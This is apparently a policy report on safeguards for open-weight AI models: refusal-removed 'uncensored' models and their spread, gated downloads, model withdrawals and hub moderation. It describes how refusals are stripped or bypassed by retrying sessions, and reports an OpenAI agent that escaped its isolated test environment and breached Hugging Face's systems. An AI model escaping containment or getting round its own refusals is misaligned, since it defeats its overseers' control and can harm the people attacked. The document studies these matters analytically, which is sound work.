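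Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a new model with existing ones also has a weakness. If ten developers in a row each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that its model added little danger, yet the tenth model may be far more dangerous than the first. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High level.

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. Among the ten model families that Casper and colleagues reviewed, only gpt-oss came with a test of this kind. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still argued that developers should treat such tests as necessary before an open release. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* objects that the decision to release rests entirely on the developer's judgement, with no shared standards.

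Z.ai's two-week delay was a different kind of precaution. A developer can stop casual users by strengthening refusals, but won't learn from that what the model could do without them. Anthropic answered part of that question for GLM-5.3 a month after Z.ai released the weights, when Z.ai could no longer recall them.

### Users who prefer the old model

Even a safeguard that nobody can remove affects only the people who use the model it was trained into. Downloaded weights don't expire, so anyone who dislikes a new version can keep using the old one.

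Stability AI used an automatic filter to remove sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, which it released in November 2022. Many users complained that the new version was worse at nudes, at people in general, and at imitating celebrities and named artists. About two weeks later, the company released version 2.1 with a less aggressive filter, explaining that the first one had also removed many harmless pictures of people. Much of the community kept building on version 1.5 anyway.

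The evidence here is mostly complaints and the continued popularity of the older version, which doesn't prove that users will reject any filtered model. Stability AI had also replaced the part of the model that interprets the user's prompt. The new part was trained on different data, which probably explains much of the model's trouble imitating artists and depicting celebrities. Adapters made for version 1.5 also didn't work with version 2, so people who had collected dozens of them had a reason to stay with the older version that was unrelated to nudity. Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these factors mattered.

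Other developers may learn the most from the false positives. A filter that makes a model worse at drawing people annoys almost everyone who uses the model, including those who never wanted sexual images. The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caused no such visible loss of quality, and few hobbyists would notice that their chatbot knew little about dangerous viruses. A developer could probably adopt a similar filter without losing many users.

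The few people who did want the filtered knowledge could still use another model. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, other open models already performed comparably on most of the biology tasks, so stricter filtering by OpenAI alone would have made little difference to an attacker. The makers of all similarly capable open models would have to filter the knowledge too to keep it out of reach.

Older unfiltered models would remain available even then, though they may become less attractive. Someone making pictures at home can be happy with a model from 2022, but an attacker who wants the strongest available help has a reason to switch to a newer one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier.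 When open models improve that quickly, putting safeguards in the next release matters more than the lack of them in earlier models.

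## Models shared with their refusals removed

Some people see a language model's refusals as a flaw. They alter the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and many upload the altered version for others to use. These versions, which uploaders call "uncensored" or "abliterated", usually keep most of the original model's abilities.

The uploaders have their own norm that a model should answer whatever its user asks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that his tool "turns a model into an answering machine".

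People who hold this norm judge models by their refusal rate on harmful requests, as safety researchers do, but they want the rate to be low rather than high. Uploaders advertise low rates, and Stokel-Walker found one who claimed that a model refused only 7.5 percent of such requests.

The labels are fairly accurate. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested 20 modified models with unsafe requests on subjects such as election disinformation and crime. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of the requests on average, compared with 19.2 percent for unmodified models. Some modified models with 14 billion weights complied as often as ones with 70 billion. But compliance only means that a model tried to answer, and a small model's answer may be wrong or useless.

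### How many there are

Three counts of these models seem to contradict one another. Sokhansanj examined 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face in 2025. The AI security firm 10a Labs, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), counted 12,360 published between January 2024 and early March 2026. But in July 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, the hub had a little over 6,500 models with the relevant tags. Anyone who graphed these figures together would conclude that the number nearly halved in four months.

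The figures differ because the searches were different. Sokhansanj looked for eighteen keywords in names, tags and model cards. Some, such as "uncensored", clearly indicate that a model's refusals have been removed, but others, such as "roleplay", can also appear on models with their refusals intact. The July figure covers only three tags, so it leaves out uploaders who described their models differently.

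10a Labs ran the widest search, using 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checking everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates, and GPT-5 rejected 30 percent as false matches. The firm didn't compare GPT-5's decisions with human judgements, so nobody knows how many were wrong. All three searches would also tend to miss models whose uploaders didn't say they had removed the refusals.

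The 12,360 repositories consist of 3,471 original refusal-removed models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets for removing refusals or otherwise making models harmful. Several repositories can hold essentially the same model. If one person removes a model's refusals and three others each upload a compressed version of the result, the hub has four repositories but only one altered model. The originals also overlap, because two people who separately alter the same base model produce two originals.

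Without the datasets, the total is 12,182 models, about 0.4 percent of the 2.9 million on Hugging Face two months later. This percentage is a poor measure of use, though, because about half the models on the hub have hardly any downloads.

### Who makes them and who copies them

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published an original, and 61 percent of them had published only one. Twenty-two accounts made 31 percent of the originals. Compression is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies. Only 24 percent of the accounts that published originals also published compressed copies.

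Downloads are concentrated too. Sokhansanj found that the top 5 percent of providers received more than 60 percent of downloads, though repeated downloads make this only a rough measure of their share of users.

Some of the people who make copies clearly want models without refusals. One of the three largest accounts chose what to compress by looking for words such as "uncensored". Another had compressed more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and 10a Labs counted only 364 of its uploads as refusal-removed. The fourth-largest account belonged to a volunteer group that converts models for Apple computers. Accounts like the last two spread refusal-removed models as part of a general service, whatever their owners think of refusals.

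The largest account takes requests, so users can ask for a version that fits their computer without knowing how to make one. Its page has about 3,000 discussions. Compressing a model that doesn't refuse normally produces another model that doesn't refuse, even if the uploader includes no notice or licence file and leaves the model card blank.

Uploaders mostly seem to work on whichever base models are popular. In early 2024, Chinese models made up 1 percent of the new repositories that 10a Labs identified. By the second quarter of 2025 their share was 55 percent, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen, and it has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. The firm attributes the rise to Qwen's wide use and sees no sign that uploaders deliberately turned to Chinese models.

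### How quickly they appear

Production rose sharply after Weidmann released his tool in late 2025. 10a Labs counted about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of producers went from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The tool accounted for a little over half of the new originals. Other or unknown methods accounted for about 155 a month, still well above the earlier 89. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, since a fifth of all originals had no information about the method. If not, the tool explains most of the increase but not all of it.

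Nobody seems to have measured how soon after a major release a version with its refusals removed appears. One account worked through 72 families of base models in 79 days, but some of those families may have been old. In early October 2026, little more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, an important model, Hugging Face took down a version advertised for cyberattacks. Somebody had therefore altered the model by then, possibly much earlier.

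Researchers could measure the delay between a model's release and its first refusal-removed version by finding both dates for the fifty most downloaded base models of a year. Hugging Face records each repository's creation date, so this would take little work. Developers could use the results to estimate how long a safeguard that depends on refusals is likely to work against people who wait for someone else to remove it.

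### What the copies mean for removal

There are about 2.4 compressed copies for every original. 10a Labs concludes that deleting originals doesn't meaningfully reduce availability, because people can still get the copies.

The number of copies per original varies widely between producers, though. One account's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies by other people, or more than nine each on average. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two, and some may have had none. Deleting an original that nobody has copied could remove the only public version. The conclusion is therefore convincing for popular models, which matter most, but weaker for the many obscure ones.

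Most of the copies in the count are also on Hugging Face, which could delete them along with the original, but it would have to find them first, and some uploaders don't record where a model came from. Copies in other registries and on private computers would remain.

10a Labs points out that action against a few large copying accounts would affect far more models than action against the same number of producers. One of those copying accounts, which had the second-largest number of copies (936), disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after the firm collected its data. 10a Labs states that copies persist elsewhere, but it doesn't say how many of the 936 are still available or how many downloads moved to other versions. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the disappearance made much difference. Compression is largely automatic, so another account could probably take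 over the work if enough people wanted it.

### Applications built on them

10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that integrate, recommend or default to a model with its refusals removed. General chatbots made up 37 percent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16 percent. Another 92 were for sexual role-play or storytelling.

The firm classified 411 of the applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers programs designed for hacking, fraud or malware, and content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Hacking tools can be legitimate, since companies hire people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. The other 75 percent of applications were ambiguous, meaning they could be used for good or ill.

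These project counts don't show how many people use the projects. Together the applications had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, an average of seven each. Many are probably personal experiments. But 110 mention the messaging service Telegram, where a single bot can serve people who have never installed a model.

The timing suggests that convenience matters more than the number of models. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, months before the surge in model production. According to 10a Labs, it coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43 percent of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14 percent.

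One family of models, which Ollama offers in its own registry, is used in 30 percent of the applications. This resembles the spread of safetensors, where most people also used what their software provided. But ordinary open models became better and more popular during 2025 too, so some of the growth may reflect more people building applications of all kinds.

Companies also take part. A commercial AI service paid a well-known producer to make a refusal-removed model, and advertised a refusal rate of 2.2 percent. Others uploaded 73 copies to Hugging Face, and 77 GitHub projects use either the model or the company's paid service. Such services were rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models.

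### The case for sharing them

Safety researchers need models that don't refuse. A large company can make its own, as OpenAI did to test gpt-oss, but a small university group may have less time and money to do so. Sokhansanj could compare 20 altered models because other people had already published them.

Writers complain instead that refusals get in the way of legal work that harms nobody. A crime novelist may want a convincing blackmail letter, and a romance writer may want a sex scene between adults. The storytelling and role-play projects on GitHub suggest that some people want models for this purpose, although the projects' makers could also be avoiding rules against much less innocent material.

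Other people object to who makes the rules. A company in California or Hangzhou decides what its model will discuss with users all over the world, who have no say in the decision. Governments can also influence these decisions. DeepSeek's models, for example, avoid subjects that the Chinese state censors, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, or repeat the official line on them. In 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on these subjects.

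Perplexity's version is a good argument for letting people change a model's refusals, but not for removing all of them. Perplexity chose certain political subjects, whereas someone who downloads a general refusal-removed model to read about Tiananmen Square also gets a model that will help with fraud. Defenders could reply that any narrower list would still be somebody's choice about what other adults may read, and that the law already punishes fraud. People who accept this reply will want to hold the user responsible for misuse. Those who reject it tend to think the supplier of the model shares the responsibility, especially when the user is anonymous and the victim has nobody to sue.

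### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted AI models to help them work through a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

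The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own computers. It helped them reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an incident.

People soon cited the episode in a wider argument over limits on AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do.

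The breach shows that safeguards can obstruct the people they should protect, even when delay is dangerous. But GLM-5.2 was an ordinary open-weight model, and nobody had to remove its refusals. Running it locally was enough to avoid the commercial providers' filters. Its own safeguards may also have been less strict, since the US government's testers described its performance on safeguards and security as mixed. The incident is therefore good evidence for the value of open weights and of reducing false alarms, but only indirect evidence for the value of removing refusals. A defender might still need a model without refusals if the ordinary model also refused.

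Hugging Face added that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. It didn't yet know which model the attacker had used, and an unrestricted open-weight model was one possibility. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its own agent had carried out the breach, as Cameron reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (2026). OpenAI's technical report describes an internal test with certain safeguards disabled, in which the models escaped their isolated environment. Because these were closed, company-controlled models, the attack provides no evidence about the effect of sharing altered weights publicly.

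### Whether ready-made models add much

Defenders of sharing often point out, correctly, that a determined criminal could remove a model's refusals without help. Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model in 2024 for under $200.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts the point about determined criminals. But he told Stokel-Walker it was unhelpful for Hugging Face to make such models available "to one and all". An angry teenager or a small-time fraudster may download an altered model but be unwilling to spend an evening learning to alter one. The GitHub figures support Woodward's view, since application developers overwhelmingly used what was easy to install.

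How much this matters depends on which models people can run. About 41 percent of the repositories that 10a Labs counted hold models with 3 to 8 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop or graphics card. These are much less capable than the best open models, such as GLM-5.2, which has about 753 billion weights and would take up nearly 400 gigabytes even after compression to 4 bits per weight. Someone who can afford the computers for that can probably also find the skill to remove its refusals.

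So the people who benefit most from ready-made copies are often limited to weaker models. This makes the copies less worrying for sophisticated cyberattacks than for harassment or fraud, where a small model may write well enough. That could change because small models keep improving, and because a paid service or a Telegram bot can run a large model for customers who have no suitable computer.

Automatic tools weaken Woodward's point somewhat, because they leave fewer people who can use an altered model but can't make one. Even so, users have to know that such a tool exists and wait for it to finish. These small obstacles may stop casual users, but no study has compared how many people give up when a ready-made model isn't available.

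### Attacks with open models

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Its guide *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) explains how to defend against them. The NCSC attributed the rise to attackers using automated frameworks, originally built for red-teaming, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that companies host.

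The attacks' effects ranged from outages to attackers taking control of systems. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency stressed none of the weaknesses were new. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

This is evidence that criminals do harm with open models, but not evidence about refusal-removed models, which neither news report mentions. The agency's phrase also combines open models with resold access to closed ones, and the reports don't give separate figures. If most of the attackers were using resold access, deleting every refusal-removed model from Hugging Face would have had little effect on the rise.

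Some attackers apparently don't need altered models. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that many groups were using older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards "are easy to overcome". If the model refused, the attacker could start a new session and try again. Johnson describes a case in which an attacker gave an agent only basic instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw at a healthcare organisation in Argentina.

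Loui's account suggests that models with their refusals removed matter less to attackers, but it also weakens one argument for sharing them. If a criminal can get past an ordinary model's refusals by asking again, a novelist or a security analyst often can too. An altered model would then mainly save time for criminals and legitimate users alike. The time saved could still matter a great deal in automated attacks, where an agent may send thousands of requests and each refusal interrupts the work.

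To connect the uploads to harm, investigators would have to record which model an attacker used and whether somebody had removed its refusals. They could sometimes learn this from files on a seized computer or an exposed server. They would then have to judge whether the attack would have failed, or taken much longer, with an ordinary open model. CrowdStrike says it is tracking dozens of groups that use AI agents, so it and similar companies may already have some of the evidence.

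## Gated downloads and withdrawn releases

Developers who worry about who will end up with a model's weights can gate the download, requiring people to accept terms or get approval first. They can also take the model down if they become worried after releasing it. Both measures apply only to the developer's own page, so their effect depends on how easily people can get the model elsewhere.

### How a gate works

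Models on Hugging Face have no gate unless the uploader turns one on. According to Hugging Face's guide *Gated models*, anyone who wants a gated model has to log in, open its page in a browser, and agree to share their username and email address with the uploader. The uploader can also write terms for people to accept and add questions, for instance about their employer, country and intended use.

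Automatic approval, the default, lets anyone who completes the form download the model immediately, while manual approval keeps the files locked until the uploader accepts the request. The uploader can download a list of everyone who applied, with names, email addresses and dates. They can also cut off anyone's access to the page at any time, but this doesn't affect files the person has already downloaded.

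Even an automatic gate has some value. It shows the terms to people who would never open a licence file and records their agreement, which would help a developer who sued over a forbidden use. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, they can email a warning to everyone who accepted the terms.

Manual approval delays access and lets publishers refuse it. In the forum thread *Gated Models*, a Stanford lab that shares medical models says it asks applicants for details such as valid ethics training and rejects forms with errors. The lab complains that Hugging Face's website gives it no way to tell applicants why it rejected them.

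Neither kind of gate lets the developer see what people do with the model afterwards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests looking for indirect signs of use, such as altered versions on public hubs or abuse of the developer's own hosted models, but says these don't fully show how people use the model.

Most downloads don't involve a gate. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of heavily downloaded models, gated models accounted for about 3.6 percent of downloads in 2025, up from almost none before 2023. Only a third of the gated downloads were of models that required people to share information as well as accept conditions.

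### The LLaMA leak

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a noncommercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta said it would consider applications case by case, a stricter gate than most on Hugging Face. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

The link used BitTorrent, in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central copy to delete. CyberScoop reported that someone proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page.

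Meta sent takedown requests, and after its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), GitHub acted against 403 repositories, one original and its copies. This made the weights harder to find on GitHub, but the torrents kept working. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but it defended its release strategy.

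A gate like Meta's fails if even one approved person shares the files. Suppose each recipient independently has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking them. With N recipients, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.995^N, which is 39 percent for 100 recipients and more than 99 percent for 1,000. Careful vetting lowers the risk per person, but making a model useful to a whole research field requires approving many people.

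U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta that June and called the leak predictable. They asked how many researchers the company had approved, and whether it had considered letting them use the model on Meta's own systems. That would have kept the weights private but limited what researchers could do with them.

### Copies without a gate

Meta kept a gate for later Llama models but stopped trying to confine the weights to approved people. The Llama 3 licence lets recipients copy and distribute the model, so someone who uploads it again without a gate does not necessarily break the agreement. One such copy, DJ-Research's *Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct*, has no gate but includes both Meta's licence and its list of forbidden uses.

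People who can't get access from Meta soon hear about these copies. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user was waiting for access to several Llama models when another user suggested the ungated copies from Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software. The first user decided to use them. In *Request to download / access Llama 3.3 rejected*, someone whom Meta had turned down without explanation got the same advice and a suggestion to try Mistral or Qwen models. Neither person seems to have wanted the models for anything harmful.

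Gates on models with open-source licences are even easier to avoid. In *Disable "gated access", it is Apache 2*, a discussion of a gated model with an Apache licence, kno10 pointed out that anyone could legally put a copy on an ungated page, which would spoil the developer's download statistics.

Still, many people download the gated version. In March 2026, Featherless AI, a company that hosts open models, listed 4.09 million downloads for Meta's gated Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, about 18 times as many as the roughly 227,000 for Unsloth's copy. In August, the page for Unsloth's *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct* showed about 391,000 downloads in the previous month.

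That ratio probably exaggerates how many people used the gate. It includes automated downloads, and *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, warns that these inflate the totals for small models in particular. The ratio also leaves out compressed versions. In the cleaner data of Longpre and colleagues, a compressed version of this model had 1.0 percent of downloads among models created in the year to August 2025. Meta's original was not in the top ten, where the lowest share was 0.8 percent. A derivative has no gate unless its uploader adds one, so many people who run Llama may never have seen Meta's form.

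### Gates on refusal-removed models

Some people who upload models with refusals removed also use gates. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of methods for removing refusals, altered ten base models and released most of the results so that others could check the findings and test defences. Other people had already published versions without refusals for nine of the ten. The study found no such version of the tenth, OLMo-2-32B, and put its own five altered versions of that model behind a gate that approves requests automatically.

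The paper acknowledges that this gate records who gets the weights but "does not limit who can obtain" them. It might deter someone who doesn't want to leave an email address, though anyone can open a new account. If nobody else has published a version without refusals, everyone who asks gets the first one, and any of them could upload it elsewhere. By contrast, the study withheld its altered versions of Gemma-2-27B entirely.

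Other uploaders add long terms in which the user promises to obey the law and takes responsibility for whatever the model produces. These terms may remind well-meaning users to be careful and could help the uploader in a dispute. They do little for victims of fraud or harassment, because the uploader cannot tell whether users keep their promise. Nobody appears to have compared what people do with gated and ungated versions of these models.

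### WizardLM-2

In April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a language model fine-tuned from one by Mistral, and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. In a post reproduced by Android Authority, the team apologised because it had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing that Microsoft required, and said it was completing the test.

404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to the same two sites before Microsoft finished removing it. OctoAI, a hosting company, had just started offering the model and kept it online under another name. The company noticed a surge of interest from people who assumed the model was toxic because it had been withdrawn.

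OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* suggests that they were wrong. An outside firm ran 9,900 test prompts and gave the model an average score of 98.33 out of 100 (higher is safer), compared with 89.46 for the Mistral model it was based on. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good result. Only 50 of the prompts were deliberate attacks, and the test measured insults, threats and similar output, so it wouldn't have shown whether the model could help with a crime.

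The withdrawal enforced an existing Microsoft rule. According to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, the company's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication. Microsoft declined to comment to 404 Media, and there is no public sign that it changed its procedure afterwards. The episode may have reminded other Microsoft teams to run the test, but it did little to limit access to this model.

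### Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, an American AI company, removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on August 29, 2024, almost two years after the model became public. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining.

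Runway may also have removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 because of concerns about sexual abuse images of children. In December 2023, the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported that LAION, a database used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to such images. He wanted developers to withdraw models trained on LAION that could still produce them. Another researcher, David Evan Harris, asked Runway why version 1.5 was still available, and the company removed it days later. The timing suggests a connection, but Runway didn't mention abuse in its statement.

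By then people had many private copies, and a public replacement also appeared. It was posted by SD v1.5 community, a group that preserves old Stable Diffusion models. The files on the group's page date from September 6 and 7, little more than a week after the removal. In November 2025, the group's copy of the main model showed 2.36 million downloads.

Longpre and colleagues report downloads for models whose pages were created in the year to August 2025. One copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked second with 2.4 percent of downloads, and another ranked fifth with 1.1 percent. Together they had more downloads than DeepSeek's R1, which ranked first with 2.8 percent. Some of the Stable Diffusion downloads probably came from old software that downloads the model automatically. Longpre and colleagues use the one-year limit to exclude such traffic, but it doesn't exclude new copies of old models.

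The main effect on users seems to have been inconvenience. In July 2025, aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum how to accept the licence on Runway's page, which no longer existed. Another user gave the address of a copy with the same content.

The withdrawal doesn't seem to have changed Runway's later practice either, since the company had already turned to closed video models. LAION, by contrast, took down its database after Thiel's report and published a new version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images removed. Future developers can train on the cleaner data, but the new version doesn't change models already trained on the old one.

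### VibeVoice

On August 25, 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between four voices. On September 5, Microsoft wrote on its *VibeVoice* (2025) GitHub page that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe those uses.

At first, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the page and would keep it disabled until it was confident that such use was "no longer possible". It later replaced this statement with one saying it had removed the text-to-speech code. Microsoft could not have met the original condition, because users had posted a backup by September 4, the day before the announcement.

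The withdrawal was also partial. Microsoft removed the code and the larger model but still offered the smaller model's weights on Hugging Face. Other people continued to host the larger model, and in August 2026 a copy converted to work with Hugging Face's standard software, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, was available.

Unlike the other two withdrawals, this one preceded a visible change in what the developer released. In December 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller text-to-speech model. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, it supplied the voices as ready-made numerical files and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact the team. Microsoft didn't say that the earlier misuse prompted this design, but it seems likely.

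### Replacing a model

When a model is withdrawn, people still want what it did for them. A successor can meet that need, and some people will switch even if they know nothing about the safety problem. Developers of open-weight models can't force anyone to update, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so the new version has to be attractive.

VibeVoice offers some encouraging evidence that users will switch from an older model to a newer one. In July 2026, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face showed 649,000 downloads for the Realtime model and 35,100 for the older one. But these counts exclude unofficial copies, and Realtime responds faster, so many of its users may have needed live speech and never tried the older model. Anyone who wants to imitate a particular person's voice also has a good reason to keep using the original, so most ordinary users could switch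 without much effect on misuse.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows that releasing a newer model isn't always enough to get people to stop using an older one. ZXC172 tells visitors to *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archived copy, that the model is several generations behind, yet copies of the model remained among the most popular downloads. The adapters and software that had kept people from moving to Stable Diffusion 2 probably still gave them a reason to stay with 1.5.

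A successor is more likely to replace an older model if it suits the same users and uses. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its own download process and recommends Llama 3.3 70B as a better-performing model of the same size. Meta gave no safety reason for the change, but a developer could use the same approach to move people to a model with stronger safeguards.

Researchers could measure the effect of a recall more directly by adding up the downloads of Runway's page and every identifiable copy, before and after August 2024, to see whether total use fell or moved to the copies. Longpre and colleagues have published weekly download figures from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover the year after Runway's withdrawal.

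## How hubs moderate uploaded models

A developer who withdraws a model is acting on their own doubts, but a hub often has to judge models whose uploaders see nothing wrong with them. As on a social media site, users report a model and a moderator decides whether it breaks a rule. A moderator can usually judge a post by looking at it, but a file of weights shows only numbers, so the moderator has to run the model or rely on the uploader's description.

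### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Some uploads contain unlawful material. A dataset can include abuse images or stolen medical records, and a language model can memorise passages of a copyrighted book and repeat them. These cases are the closest to ordinary moderation because the material is in the file, although extracting a memorised passage from a model may take thousands of prompts.

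Other uploads contain nothing unlawful but serve one abusive purpose. An example is an adapter that makes an image generator produce nude pictures of a particular actress. A rule against unlawful images may not cover the adapter, because no such picture exists until somebody runs it. But the purpose of such uploads is usually obvious from the name, description or sample images.

General-purpose models are the hardest to moderate. An image editor that can remove someone's coat can often remove their shirt too, and a model that finds security flaws is useful both to people who fix them and to people who want to break in. A moderator can test what such a model can do, but the harm depends on what each user asks for.

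Moderators who check each file separately can also miss harm that comes from combining files that look harmless on their own. Before Civitai banned adapters of real people in 2025, it allowed them but prohibited sexual images of those people. Someone could download an adapter for an actress's face, combine it with a pornographic image model on their own computer, and make the images the site prohibited.

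Testing each of Hugging Face's 2.9 million models for just five minutes would also take staff about 240,000 hours, or 120 years of full-time work for one person. Five minutes is far too short to find out what a language model will do.

In June 2022, a model called GPT-4chan forced Hugging Face to deal with these questions in public. Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine learning, had fine-tuned an open language model on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racism. He used the model to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the board, without telling its users, and he uploaded the weights to Hugging Face.

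The model had possible research uses, such as studying hateful speech or testing software that detects it. After a long argument on the model's page, the company restricted access and then disabled it. It left the page up, with a notice that gave generating hate speech or spam as examples of misuse.

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes this sort of decision as weighing the tensions in each context. Hugging Face considers where a model came from, how its developers handle it, and how people have used it. GPT-4chan was a fairly easy case by these criteria, since its developer had already tried it on people who hadn't agreed to take part. Most new uploads have no record of use for a moderator to consider.

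GitHub, which mainly hosts software code, relies on similar evidence. In 2019 it removed copies of an app that undressed women in photographs. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* now prohibits projects that are designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, or that encourage or "suggest in any way" doing so. Staff consider a project in context, including how its makers have configured and marketed it. This allows general image editors to stay on the site, but it also gives makers of abusive tools a reason to describe them blandly.

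### How Hugging Face handles a report

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy with commentary, lists possible penalties, including removing content, disabling access to it, and suspending or closing an account. It also quotes a passage under which clear violations are "subject to immediate action". Users who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to an outside body that settles disputes.

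The company also reserves the right to act against content outside its listed categories if developments in AI create new risks, as ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* points out. This helps staff respond to unforeseen abuse, but uploaders can't know in advance what content it covers.

Hugging Face requires uploaders to act even before anyone complains. They must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people could use their upload to generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. Hugging Face added this requirement after warnings from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. For an image model, the steps might include leaving certain pictures out of the training data or adding a filter to the demo.

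In its 2023 policy update, Hugging Face made consent a core value and promised to intervene in disputes between users and uploaders "only when necessary". *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) encourages people to discuss these disputes openly.

According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, a user who reports a repository chooses a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writes a description. The site then opens a public discussion. Reports about comments go to the company's moderation team instead.

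Public reports work well for a broken file or a licence dispute, because the uploader can reply and other people can add evidence. They work much less well for a woman who has found a model made to produce nude pictures of her, because her complaint would draw attention to the model and could reveal her identity to people who want to use it. She can write to the company's safety address instead, if she knows about it.

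Staff have several options short of removal. They or the uploader can add a "not for all audiences" label, which puts a warning in front of the page. Staff can also restrict a Space until its owner fixes it. In a discussion titled *Illegal or restricted content*, the staff member no-mad told a Space's owner that prohibited pictures had been found in its gallery after a private report. The owner could still open and edit the Space, and no-mad offered to reinstate it once the owner removed the pictures or added guardrails.

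This approach makes sense for someone who put up an image generator and didn't foresee what visitors would make with it, but less sense for someone who uploads dozens of models for making sexual images of celebrities. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported on several such collections. One model depicted a teenage-looking version of an actress and had been up for almost five months.

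Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had found. The company removed some, left others, and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded large numbers of these models. A spokesperson said staff were always working to identify such content and asked people to report it, but did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company also searched for it proactively.

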